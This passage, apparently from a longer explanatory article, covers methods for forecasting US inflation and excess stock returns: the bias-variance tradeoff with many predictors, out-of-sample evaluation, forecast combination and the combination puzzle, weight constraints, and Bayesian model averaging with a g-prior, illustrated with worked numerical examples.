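# Combining forecasts or shrinking one model: equal weights, Bayesian model averaging, LASSO and principal components in forecasting inflation and stock returns

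## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

Central banks, investors and academic economists forecast inflation and stock returns from data sets with more than a hundred candidate predictors. A predictor is a variable known today, such as the unemployment rate or the dividend yield, that may help forecast later inflation or returns. A single ordinary regression works badly with a hundred predictors. A forecaster can instead fit many small models and average their forecasts with equal weights, or weight each model by its posterior probability, which is Bayesian model averaging. LASSO and principal components each use a single model. LASSO is a regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, while principal components compress the predictors into a few weighted sums. Which method looks best depends a good deal on the variable being forecast, the benchmark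 and the measure of error.

Inflation here means the percentage change in a price index, usually over twelve months. The other target is the excess return on stocks, which is the return including dividends minus the interest rate on a riskless short-term asset. Economists call the excess return on the whole market the equity premium. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, measure it as the return on the S&P 500 index minus the Treasury bill rate. They find that it averaged 4.85% a year between 1872 and 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79%, so most of the return in a given year is unexpected. Some studies also forecast returns by industry. Bianchi and McAlinn (2018), in *Large-Scale Dynamic Predictive Regressions*, sort American companies into ten industries and weight each company's return by its market value.

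### The predictive regression and its data

The starting point for both targets is the linear predictive regression:

y(t+1) = a + b′x(t) + e(t+1)

Here y(t+1) is next period's inflation or excess return, x(t) is the list of p predictors at time t, and b holds one coefficient for each. The error e(t+1), with variance σ², is the part that nobody could have forecast from x. Least squares chooses a and b to minimize the sum of squared errors over the past T observations. If every coefficient in b is zero, only the intercept a remains, and the forecast is the average of past values of y.

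Predictors for inflation often come from FRED-MD, a free monthly dataset of American macroeconomic series. McCracken and Ng (2015), in *FRED-MD*, built it with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis to spare researchers the work of splicing discontinued series and to let them compare methods on the same data. It began with 134 series, most starting in January 1959, that cover output, employment, housing, orders, money, interest rates, prices and the stock market. Each comes with a suggested transformation, such as conversion to a growth rate. The set of series changes over time. Seven business-survey series were removed in 2016 at their owner's request, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Changes to FRED-MD*. McCracken and Ng (2021), in *FRED-QD*, put the total at 128, and macroforecast's *FRED-MD* (2026), the documentation of a forecasting program, lists 126.

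The counterpart for stock returns is the dataset Welch and Goyal assembled and put online. It covers valuation ratios (dividends, earnings or book value relative to price), interest rates and the spreads between them, inflation, the variance of daily stock returns, companies' net issues of shares, and the ratio of investment to capital. The longest series go back to the 1870s, and many others start around 1920. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested 29 variables from 26 later papers alongside the original 17, using data through 2021.

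### Why a hundred predictors fit the past and miss the future

Suppose history could run many times over, with the same true coefficients but fresh errors, and a forecaster estimated the regression anew each time. Bias is the distance between the average of the resulting forecasts and the best possible forecast, a + b′x. Variance measures how widely the separate forecasts scatter around their own average. The expected squared error of a forecast is then

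σ² + bias² + variance

With the right predictors, least squares is unbiased, but its forecasts have variance because all p coefficients are estimated from the same T observations and each picks up some of their noise. By a standard rule, this adds σ² × p/T to the squared error. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) explains that the rule applies when the predictors have fixed values and errors are measured only at those values. In real forecasting, the predictors take new values. If these are normally distributed and the observations are independent, the exact addition is σ² × p/(T − p − 1), which is always larger than the rule gives. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives this formula in a few lines.

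With 25 years of monthly data (T = 300) and p = 100 predictors, the rule adds 0.33σ² to the expected squared forecast error, while the exact formula adds (100/199)σ², or about 0.50σ², for a total of 1.50σ² on new data. The average squared residual in the estimation sample is only (1 − p/T)σ², or 0.67σ², because the 100 free coefficients fit a third of the noise.

| Predictors (T = 300) | Squared error in sample | Addition by the p/T rule | Exact addition | Share of variance needed to break even |
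|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997σ² | 0.003σ² | 0.003σ² | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.97σ² | 0.03σ² | 0.03σ² | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.67σ² | 0.33σ² | 0.50σ² | 33% |
| 200 | 0.33σ² | 0.67σ² | 2.02σ² | 67% |

The last column compares the regression with a forecast that ignores every predictor and uses the mean. The two are equally accurate when the predictors truly explain a share p/(T − 1) of the target's variance. With a hundred predictors, the regression is more accurate only if they explain more than a third of the variance, which is unrealistic for monthly stock returns. These figures are only a guide, because economic series move slowly and are far from independent.

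A forecaster can reduce error by accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. Campbell and Thompson (2008) observe in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* that even a false restriction from theory improves a forecast if it cuts the variance by more than it raises the bias. One of their restrictions sets a coefficient to zero whenever its estimated sign contradicts theory. LASSO and principal components also accept some bias to reduce variance, but by different means.

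### Forecasting as if the future were unknown

An out-of-sample forecast uses only data available before the date being forecast. To produce a series of them, a researcher estimates the regression on an initial stretch of data, forecasts the next month, adds that month to the data and estimates again. *Out-of-sample predictability in predictive regressions with many predictor candidates* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2023) uses this scheme, called an expanding window. A rolling window keeps a constant length by dropping the oldest month whenever it adds a new one. This helps when the coefficients drift, but it can add a lot of variance. With 100 predictors and a ten-year window of 120 months, the exact formula gives an added variance of (100/19)σ², more than five times σ².

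The researcher must also decide when the forecasts begin. Starting early means basing the first forecasts on very little data, but starting late leaves few forecasts to judge. Welch and Goyal consider any choice ultimately ad hoc and try three versions. One starts forecasting 20 years after a variable's data begin, another starts in 1965, and the third discards all data from before 1927.

A test's result also depends on whether it uses only data the forecaster could have seen. Statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes years later, so a test on today's revised data gives the forecaster of 2005 employment numbers that nobody had in 2005. A real-time test uses vintages, the data files as they stood at each date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis offers monthly vintages from August 1999 onwards on its *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page. Figures are also published with a delay, so Welch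 and Goyal hold inflation back by a month in their monthly regressions.

Studies disagree on how much data revisions distort the results. *Macroeconomic cycles and bond return predictability* (Soccorsi and Tsakou, 2025) cites a study in which macroeconomic factors no longer predicted bond returns when real-time data were used. It also cites a reply that used the latest vintage available at each date instead of first releases, and found that interest rate forecasts were nearly as accurate as with revised data.

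### Measures of success

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared forecast error, in the units of the target. Out-of-sample R-squared compares a model with a benchmark, the simple forecast it has to beat:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

A positive value means the model did better. The following worked example uses four invented monthly stock returns, in per cent, and keeps the historical average at 0.5 for simplicity.

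| Month | Return | Historical average | Model | Squared error, average | Squared error, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 12.25 | 10.89 |
| 2 | −3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12.25 | 11.56 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.25 | 2.56 |
| Sum | | | | 29.00 | 27.26 |

The out-of-sample R-squared is 1 − 27.26/29.00, or 6%. The RMSE falls only from 2.69 to 2.61, and the model does worse than the average in the fourth month.

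The out-of-sample R-squared has no lower limit, unlike the R-squared of a least-squares fit. When Welch and Goyal combined their predictors in one "kitchen sink" regression for annual returns, its adjusted R-squared was 13.8% in sample and −139% out of sample. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) shows that R-squared equals the squared correlation between forecast and outcome in sample, but not out of sample. Forecasts that move in the right direction but much too far can correlate with returns and still be less accurate than the average return.

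If returns are truly unpredictable, Campbell and Thompson point out, the expected out-of-sample R-squared is negative, because estimating a coefficient whose true value is zero adds error to the forecasts. They would therefore read a score of exactly zero as weak evidence of predictability. Significance tests have a related problem. The usual test, by Diebold and Mariano, divides the average difference in squared errors by its standard error. But the historical average is the regression with b = 0, so when there is nothing to predict, the two sets of errors become identical in large samples. Gonzalo and Pitarakis explain that the difference and its variance then both shrink to zero, and the ratio has no well-defined limit. Welch and Goyal avoid this problem by simulating 10,000 histories without predictability and taking most of their critical values from them.

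RMSE and R-squared measure the accuracy of single-number forecasts, but some methods produce a probability density. The log predictive score takes the log of the density that a forecast gave to the value that occurred, and sums it over time. Suppose two forecasters both expect inflation of 2% and describe their uncertainty with a normal distribution, one with a standard deviation of 1 point and the other of 0.5. If inflation comes in at 2.2%, the confident forecaster scores −0.31 and the cautious one −0.94. If it comes in at 4%, the confident forecaster scores −8.23 and the cautious one −2.92. The two forecasters have the same squared error in each case. One confident miss can outweigh many months of small gains, so a method may do well on RMSE and badly on the log predictive score. Bianchi and McAlinn report the difference between two methods' scores as the log predictive density ratio.

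Return forecasts are also judged by their value to an investor, measured by the certainty equivalent return. This is the riskless return an investor would accept in place of a strategy's risky returns. To compute it, a researcher uses each forecast to divide a hypothetical investor's wealth between stocks and a riskless asset, then averages the utility of the resulting wealth W. Bianchi and McAlinn use power utility, W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with risk aversion γ = 5. Under that assumption, a strategy that gains 20% or loses 10% with equal probability returns 5% on average, but its certainty equivalent is just below zero. Accuracy does not guarantee a gain on this measure. Soccorsi and Tsakou cite forecasts of bond returns that beat the historical average in mean squared error but often produced poor portfolios.

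### Why an R-squared of one per cent a month can matter

An R-squared of 1% looks like failure, and for inflation it would be. For monthly stock returns it would be a very good result. Campbell and Thompson consider an investor who weighs average return against variance and who holds more stocks when the predictor is favourable. Compared with an investor who cannot see the predictor, the average excess return on the portfolio rises by the proportion

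R²/(1 − R²) × (1 + S²)/S²

where S is the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return on stocks divided by its standard deviation. In their monthly data since 1871, S is 0.108 and S² about 1.2%. The yardstick for R-squared is therefore itself tiny. One of their predictors, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price, had an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43% a month, enough to raise the average return by 36%. An R-squared of 1% would raise it by 88%.

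Part of that gain compensates the investor for taking more risk, and the formula leaves out trading costs and uncertainty about the coefficient. Campbell and Thompson also use the formula to argue that a regression with a large R-squared for returns is probably spurious, because the profits it implies would be too large to believe. Inflation has no such limit on its R-squared, because people can't eliminate a predictable rise in the price of bread by trading on it.

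### Benchmarks and overlapping targets

The standard benchmark for returns is the historical average. *Forecasting Stock Returns* (Rapach and Zhou, 2013) surveys a literature in which popular predictors have often failed to beat it. Campbell and Thompson compute the average from 1871 onwards even when a predictor's data start much later. The longer record favours the benchmark, but real investors had it too. A historical average would be too easy to beat for inflation, which can stay high or low for years. The inflation benchmark is instead either an autoregression, which forecasts inflation from its own recent values, or a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest figure.

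The no-change forecast of annual inflation is more accurate than it might seem, because twelve-month changes measured one month apart share eleven months. Write m(t) for the price change in month t. Annual inflation is roughly the sum of the latest twelve monthly changes, so from one month to the next it moves by m(t+1) − m(t−11), the new month minus the outgoing one. Suppose monthly changes were independent of each other, with variance s². Annual inflation would then have variance 12s², and the error of a no-change forecast one month ahead would have variance 2s². Measured against a forecast of the long-run average, that is an R-squared of 83%, with no ability to predict the new month. A forecaster who replaced the outgoing month, which is already known, with an average month would reach 92%.

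Both of Bianchi and McAlinn's targets appear to have this form. They forecast annual inflation one and three months ahead, and they describe the industry target as "monthly year-on-year total excess returns", though elsewhere they call it one-month-ahead returns. If the returns do span twelve months, the historical average is an easy benchmark for a one-month-ahead forecast to beat, because last month's figure would beat it through the overlap alone. Their inflation test has a different gap, since the competitors include neither an autoregression nor a no-change forecast.

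Overlap also makes a sample look larger than it is. Fifteen years of data yield about 180 monthly readings of an annual return but only 15 separate years. If monthly returns are independent, the standard error of the average reading is about 3.5 times (the square root of 12) what the textbook formula gives, so the t-statistic from that formula is too large by the same factor. Campbell and Thompson, who forecast annual returns from overlapping monthly data, correct their in-sample t-statistics for this. Many studies of bond returns also use overlapping annual returns. Soccorsi and Tsakou cite a check on forecasts from deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in which the evidence of predictability became weak once the returns no longer overlapped.

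## Why is a plain average of forecasts so hard to beat?

Research on combining forecasts began with a small example in Bates and Granger (1969), *The Combination of Forecasts*, which used two forecasts of the miles that airline passengers flew in each month of 1953. One came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. The other came from a Box-Jenkins model, which relates a series to its own past values and past errors. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reproduce the monthly errors. The mean squared error was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box-Jenkins and 150 for the plain average of the two, so the average was more accurate than either forecast alone.

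The average did well because the errors partly cancelled. In July, exponential smoothing was 24 units too high and Box-Jenkins 10 too low, which left the average only 7 too high. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, so the errors couldn't cancel.

### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Let s1² be the error variance of the better forecast, s2² that of the worse one, and s12 the covariance of their errors. A combination with weight w on the better forecast and 1 − w on the other has error variance

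V(w) = w²s1² + (1 − w)²s2² + 2w(1 − w)s12

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w* = (s2² − s12) / (s1² + s2² − 2s12)

The plain average has w = ½ and error variance (s1² + s2² + 2s12)/4. This is below s1², so that the average beats the better forecast, exactly when

s2² + 2s12 < 3s1²

If the errors are uncorrelated, the average therefore beats the better forecast as long as the worse forecast has less than three times the better one's error variance. Positive correlation between the errors makes it harder for the average to win. The table uses error variances of s1² = 1 and s2² = 1.5.

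| Correlation of the errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.96 | 1.18 |

The better forecast has an error variance of 1. The average's error variance is 0.81 when the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.3, and it rises to 1.11 when the correlation is 0.8. The average and the better forecast tie at a correlation of about 0.61. In the last row, the worse forecast gets a weight of −0.35 because its errors are so similar to the better forecast's that subtracting some of it removes part of the error they share.

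In the airline example, the average product of the two errors is 108. With mean squared errors in place of variances, the left side of the condition is 196 + 216 = 412 and the right side is 564, so the average wins comfortably. The best weight on Box-Jenkins, chosen in hindsight, is 0.525, and it would have reduced the mean squared error only from 150.0 with equal weights to 149.9.

The same calculation works for n forecasts. If Σ is the covariance matrix of their errors and ι a column of ones, the best weights are Σ⁻¹ι/(ι′Σ⁻¹ι). The matrix has n(n + 1)/2 separate variances and covariances, which is 3 for two forecasts, 78 for twelve and 5,050 for a hundred.

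### The forecast combination puzzle

A forecaster who knew Σ, the covariance matrix of the forecast errors, could never do worse with the best weights than with equal ones. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors, and the resulting combinations are repeatedly less accurate than the plain average. Stock and Watson (2004) named this the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set*.

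Liu and Vasnev studied unemployment forecasts up to 2019 from six regular participants in the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The plain average of the six had a mean squared error of 0.156, compared with 0.161 for a combination using weights estimated from past errors. Only one of the six forecasters beat the plain average, by less than half a per cent.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A simple explanation of the forecast combination puzzle*, blame sampling error in the weights. A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Write D for s1² + s2² − 2s12, the variance of the difference between the two errors, and V* for the lowest possible error variance. Any weight w then has error variance V* + (w − w*)²D. Equal weights therefore cost (½ − w*)²D. An estimated weight is a regression coefficient, so the p/T rule for least squares applies with p = 1, and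 estimating it from T past errors costs about V*/T. Estimation pays only if

(½ − w*)²D > V*/T

With variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.3, about 22 past errors are enough for estimated weights to beat equal weights. With the variances and covariance of the airline example, it would take about 1,400 months, or nearly 120 years. Each further forecast adds another weight to estimate, and estimating it adds another V*/T to the expected squared error.

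Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that a combination with estimated weights can be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased, because the weights are random and can be correlated with the forecasts they multiply. They conclude that estimated weights are not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even the individual forecasts.

Sampling error can't be the whole explanation. If one forecast is so good that its best weight is close to one, the plain average should lose even to a roughly estimated weight. Huang and Lee (2010) make this point in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?* and check it by simulation. In one experiment, each forecasting model uses one of two predictors, and the first predictor's coefficient is three times the second's. With 100 observations and little noise, the plain average had a mean squared error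 9.8% above that of a single regression on both predictors, while estimated weights were only 2.1% above it. When Huang and Lee raised the standard deviation of the noise eightfold, the plain average was 0.8% below the single regression and estimated weights were 1.1% above it.

In *Averaging and the optimal combination of forecasts*, Elliott (2011) therefore examines how large the gain from the best weights can be. Economic forecasters all miss the same surprises, such as an oil shock or a market crash. In the example with correlation 0.3, suppose that a common surprise with variance 9 enters both errors. It adds 9 to s1², s2² and s12 and cancels out of both w* and D, so the best weight stays at 0.64 and the possible gain stays at 0.035. But V* rises from 0.77 to 9.77, so the forecaster now needs 276 past errors instead of 22 before estimating the weight does better than averaging. The average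 should therefore be hardest to beat for targets like stock returns, where surprises make up nearly all of the variance.

These calculations assume that the forecast that has been more accurate will stay more accurate. Suppose instead that the two forecasts swap levels of accuracy after the forecaster has learned the best weights. The plain average is as accurate as before, but the old weight is now twice as far from the new optimum as ½ is. Because the loss in accuracy grows with the square of that distance, the old weights now do worse than the plain average by three times the margin by which they used to beat it.

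In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to compare the plain average of euro area forecasts with trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights, principal components and Bayesian shrinkage. Few of the alternatives beat the average for GDP growth or unemployment. More did so for inflation, but Genre and colleagues warn against assuming that such gains will last.

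Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, assume that a series is a weighted mixture of two standard processes driven by common shocks. They simulate many such series and train a neural network to forecast them. The network learns to combine directly from the history of a series, without a separate step to estimate the weights. On real data it was competitive with equal weights and sometimes better.

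The economist Jonathan Wright objects on logical grounds to any claim that equal weights are always best. Suppose three forecasts, A, B and C, each have a weight of one third, and we add a fourth that is the average of A and B. The fourth contains no new information, but weighting all four equally gives A and B three eighths each and C a quarter. If equal weights were best for the original three, they generally can't also be best for the four.

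The empirical results stand despite this objection, because the difference between a weight of a third and one of three eighths matters little when forecasts are similar. But the objection does show that a plain average depends on how someone chose the list of predictors. If a dataset has thirty labour-market series and one oil price, an average of single-predictor forecasts gives the labour market thirty times the weight of oil.

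### Averaging a small model with a larger one

The forecasts in the airline example came from two rival methods. Economists often choose instead between a small model and a larger one that contains it, such as an autoregression for inflation and the same autoregression with an unemployment rate added. If the forecaster knew the true coefficients, the larger model would always be at least as good, so there would be no reason to combine the two. Clark and McCracken (2006), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, show that averaging can still help when the coefficients must be estimated.

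Suppose that the larger model adds one predictor with true coefficient b and variance v. Leaving it out adds b²v to the expected squared error. Including it adds about σ²/T, by the p/T rule. The two sources of error are unrelated, so a combination with weight α on the small model adds

α²b²v + (1 − α)²σ²/T

which is smallest at

α = 1 / (1 + Tb²v/σ²)

The term Tb²v/σ² is the ratio of signal to noise. When it equals one, the two models are equally accurate and the best weight is one half. The average then has half the extra error of either model. Clark and McCracken derive the general version, which covers several added predictors and errors whose variance changes over time. Their derivation treats the added coefficients as small relative to the sample size, which suits predictors that help only a little.

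This special case is fairly close to practice. Signal equals noise when the predictor explains about 1/T of the target's remaining variance, or 0.33% with 25 years of monthly data. Campbell and Thompson found an out-of-sample figure of 0.43% a month for their earnings ratio. If a stock-return predictor truly explained that much, the best weight on the model without it would be 0.44, near the equal weight of 0.5.

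Clark and McCracken compared equal and estimated weights in 10,000 simulated histories per experiment, with coefficients based on quarterly US inflation. In an experiment with five added predictors and signal equal to noise, the plain average reduced mean squared error by 2.6% relative to the autoregression over the first 20 forecasts. The true best weights gave the same reduction, but estimated weights gave only 1.8%. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the reduction was 2.6% with the average and 0.9% with estimated weights.

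The best weight shifts slowly toward the larger model as data accumulate, because a longer sample makes that model more reliable. In the five-predictor experiment, the weight on the autoregression fell from 0.5 to 0.4 over 40 quarters. Combining forecasts helps less when the added predictors have a strong signal. In the experiment with food and energy prices, the larger model alone cut the mean squared error by 15.5%, and the best combination cut it by 16.1%. Clark and McCracken describe the gains from combining in their applications to real data as often modest but very consistent, and equal weights typically did at least as well as more complicated averages.

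### Combining forecasts or combining information

Huang and Lee compare two ways of forecasting with many predictors. The first runs a small regression on each predictor and combines the forecasts. The second, which they call combining information, runs a single regression on all the predictors. Econometricians have tended to prefer the single regression because it uses the information directly, but Huang and Lee show that it can forecast less accurately than the combination even when it is the correct model.

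In the simplest case, two uncorrelated predictors have equal coefficients. A regression on either predictor alone captures half of the predictable movement, so the correct forecast is the sum of the two regressions' forecasts. Averaging them halves both coefficients, which is a form of shrinkage. With 100 observations and very little noise, the average has nearly three times the mean squared error of a single regression on both predictors. With a noise standard deviation of 4, eight times each coefficient, the average's error is 0.8% lower. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.8, the average matches the regression on both at a much lower noise level, about 1, because each one-predictor regression then picks up much of the other predictor's effect.

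When the single regression is correct, its disadvantage shrinks as the sample grows. Huang and Lee also consider a regression that omits a relevant predictor, as nearly every real one must. Averaging can then remain more accurate however long the sample. The theoretical point is sound, but the advantage is tiny. In the experiment they use to illustrate it, the average was less than 0.2% better with 1,000 observations.

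They then forecast the equity premium from 1927 to 2003 with twelve predictors from the Welch and Goyal dataset. The table gives the mean squared error of their one-month forecasts divided by that of the historical average, so lower is better and 1 is a tie.

| Method | Forecasts from 1969 | Forecasts from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of twelve forecasts | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| Median of twelve forecasts | 0.989 | 0.999 |
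| Estimated weights that sum to one | 1.098 | 1.059 |
| Estimated weights, shrunk heavily towards equal | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| First principal component of the forecasts | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| One regression on all twelve predictors | 1.010 | 1.059 |
| First principal component of the predictors | 1.000 | 1.013 |

The plain average has an out-of-sample R-squared of 1.8% from 1969, which is large for monthly returns, but only 0.6% from 1980. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the figures are 1.1% and almost zero. The single regression is less accurate than the historical average in both periods. Principal components do better when Huang and Lee extract them from the forecasts, which already reflect how each predictor has related to past returns.

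Heavily shrunk weights do slightly better than the plain average, but the table shows the heaviest setting that Huang and Lee tried. Light shrinkage did worse than the historical average, and a forecaster in 1969 wouldn't have known which setting to use. The section on LASSO covers penalties, which can also pull the weights towards equality.

These results also allow a rough test of the explanations for the puzzle. Twelve weights that sum to one leave eleven to estimate. If Huang and Lee fit them on the second half of each 504-month window, as they do in their simulations, the exact formula for estimation error implies that squared error should rise by about 4.6%. The estimated weights did about 12% worse than the plain average, so sampling error under stable conditions explains less than half of the gap. Shifts in the predictors' relative performance and occasional extreme months probably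 account for much of the rest. Huang and Lee describe the individual forecasts as unstable.

### Constraints on the weights

A compromise between equal weights and freely estimated ones is to estimate the weights under a constraint. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, observe that researchers have put far more effort into criteria for choosing weights than into constraints, which they often pick arbitrarily. The most common constraints require the weights to sum to one, to lie between zero and one, or both. A rarer one requires the squares of the weights to sum to one.

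Weights that sum to one keep the combination unbiased if every forecast in it is unbiased. They also remove a source of persistent error. With weights w_i and individual errors e_i, here measured as forecast minus outcome, the combined error is

(sum of w_i − 1) × y + sum of w_i e_i

If the weights sum to 0.9, the forecast error includes a tenth of the target. When inflation stays high for years, the forecasts are repeatedly too low.

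But requiring the weights to sum to one can be wrong. In Huang and Lee's experiment with two uncorrelated predictors, the right weights are one and one, and the constraint makes the average so poor when there is little noise. For the equity premium from 1969, constrained weights did worse than free weights with an intercept, which had a ratio of 1.059.

The ban on negative weights matters most when forecasts are highly correlated, because negative weights are then most likely. Zou and colleagues explain that, for weights that sum to one, the ban has the same effect as shrinking the covariance matrix. In the example above with correlation 0.9, the ban changes the weights from 1.35 and −0.35 to 1 and 0. An unconstrained calculation would give the same weights if the covariance were 1.00 instead of 1.10 and the variance of the worse forecast were 1.30 instead of 1.50. The ban raises the error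 variance from 0.96 to 1 if the original figures are correct, but it stops the forecaster from relying on a high covariance that may be partly an accident of a short sample.

A simpler rule, which goes back to Bates and Granger, ignores the covariances and weights each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. The weights are positive and sum to one. With variances of 1 and 1.5, they are 0.6 and 0.4. At a correlation of 0.3, they give an error variance of 0.776, compared with 0.773 for the best weights and 0.809 for the plain average. Smith and Wallis also recommend leaving out the covariances, because they are hard to estimate well. But at a correlation of 0.8, the rule's error variance is 1.07, which is worse than the 1 from using the better forecast alone.

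### Correcting the average for its own past errors

Most work on combination adjusts the weights. Liu and Vasnev leave the weights alone and look at the errors of the combined forecast. In the airline example these have a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next, so a forecast that was too low last month is likely to be too low again. Their correction adds half of the latest error to the next forecast:

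corrected forecast = average forecast + 0.5 × (latest outcome − its average forecast)

This cuts the mean squared error by 31%, from 150 to 103. The original step from Box-Jenkins to the average cut it by 20%.

In the US survey, leaving out 2020 to 2022, the same correction lowered the RMSE of the average forecast one quarter ahead by 14% for unemployment and 15% for real GDP. It made no difference for consumer price inflation, where even the best fixed fraction, 0.3, lowered the RMSE by only 3%. When the pandemic years are included, the correction raised the RMSE for unemployment by 16%, because it carried enormous errors into the following quarter.

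A more serious problem is that the correction requires the current quarter's outcome, which a forecaster answering the survey in the middle of the quarter doesn't yet know. For most of the period, the large gains disappeared when Liu and Vasnev used only errors that the forecaster could already have seen. The best fixed fraction then improved the unemployment forecasts by about 1% outside the pandemic and did practically nothing for the other series, except for inflation from 2022 to mid-2025, where the gain was up to 12%.

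The correction doesn't remove the puzzle either. With the six unemployment forecasters, it lowered the mean squared error of estimated weights from 0.161 to 0.092, but it also lowered the plain average's from 0.156 to 0.080, so equal weights were still ahead. Both corrected figures depend on using the latest error early.

### A case where one predictor beat every combination

Moramarco (2021), in *Financial-cycle ratios and multi-year predictions of GDP*, reports a case in which other methods clearly beat averaging. The study uses 262 quarterly indicators to forecast US GDP growth over one to five years, and tests the forecasts on 1990 to 2017. Two indicators stand out: the ratio of house prices to the average rent of the previous ten years, and the ratio of liabilities to income among businesses that are neither financial firms nor corporations, which include landlords. Each is used in a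 small model whose only other variable is GDP growth. The table shows mean squared errors relative to those of an autoregression.

| Method | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business liabilities to income | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| House prices to rents | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Large model with Bayesian shrinkage | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| LASSO | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Principal components | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
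| Equal weights | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Weights from Bayesian model averaging | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The two-forecast condition shows why averaging fails here. At three years, the liabilities ratio has a mean squared error of 0.34, while a typical competitor that does no better than the autoregression has a mean squared error of 1. The plain average of the two beats the ratio alone only if 1 + 2s12 is below 1.02, which requires almost uncorrelated errors. Moramarco's equal-weighted combination averages nearly 250 single-predictor models, so the two good ones together get less than 1% of the weight.

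But the study picks the best indicators by ranking them all on the same years that it uses for the comparison. With 262 candidates, some will do well by luck. The penalised models and principal components also benefit from hindsight, since the table gives their best settings for each horizon, but they had far fewer settings to choose from. The test period is also short for such long horizons. Its 28 years contain fewer than six separate five-year spans and include one of the largest housing booms and busts in American history.

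Moramarco reports that the two ratios also do well in subsamples, so the financial crisis alone doesn't explain the result. Both ratios fit the data well in sample, and there are good economic reasons to expect housing and debt to matter for growth. But it is unclear whether a forecaster in 1990 would have picked these two ratios out of 262. Averaging with equal weights avoids that choice, but at three- and five-year horizons it did no better than the autoregression.

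## What does Bayesian model averaging do, and why does it often settle on one model?

Equal weights don't depend on how well each model has forecast so far. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses that record to calculate the probability that each model is the true one.

### From prior to posterior probabilities

The forecaster starts with n candidate models and gives model i a prior probability P(M_i), usually 1/n. Each model also needs a prior for its own coefficients, θ. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed data D under the model, averaged over that prior:

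P(D | M_i) = ∫ P(D | θ, M_i) P(θ | M_i) dθ

Bayes' rule turns this into the posterior probability of the model:

P(M_i | D) = P(D | M_i) P(M_i) / Σ_j P(D | M_j) P(M_j)

If f_i is the forecast density of model i, the BMA forecast is the mixture Σ P(M_i | D) f_i, and its point forecast averages the models' point forecasts with the same weights. Wright (2003) writes in *Forecasting U.S. Inflation by Bayesian Model Averaging* that only computation remains once the forecaster has chosen the models and the priors.

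Suppose two inflation models, A and B, have equal prior probabilities and the data are twice as probable under A as under B. The weights are then 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If A forecasts 2% and B 3.5%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the mixture has a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 0.87 points. The mixture is wider than either forecast because it includes the difference between their means.

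### The g-prior and its two limits

The g-prior is a common choice for linear regressions. In Wright's version, the coefficients have a normal prior centred on zero, with covariance φσ²(X′X)⁻¹, where X is the matrix of predictors. This is φ times the covariance of the least-squares estimates, so a small φ means strong shrinkage. The posterior mean of each coefficient is φ/(1 + φ) times its least-squares estimate, or half of it when φ = 1.

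The integral then has an exact solution. Let R_i² be the share of the target's sum of squares that model i explains by least squares, and p_i its number of coefficients. With T observations that don't overlap, the weight on model i is proportional to

P(M_i) × (1 + φ)^(−p_i/2) × [1 − R_i² φ/(1 + φ)]^(−T/2)

When φ = 0, the prior fixes every coefficient at zero, which makes all the models identical. The last two factors then equal one and the posterior probabilities equal the prior ones, so equal priors give equal weights. As φ rises, differences in fit affect the weights more. The table shows the weights for two models of the same size, with 200 observations and R² of 0.30 and 0.33.

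| φ | Odds for the better-fitting model | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 13 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 30 to 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 59 to 1 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 80 to 1 | 0.99 |

Wright tried values of φ from 0.5 to 20 and got the best inflation forecasts with φ between about 2 and 5. He used BMA only for the weights and kept the least-squares coefficients within each model. To allow for overlap when each observation covers h periods, he used the exponent T/(2h) instead of T/2. If the 200 observations in the table were quarterly readings of annual inflation, the odds at φ = 2 would fall from 13 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

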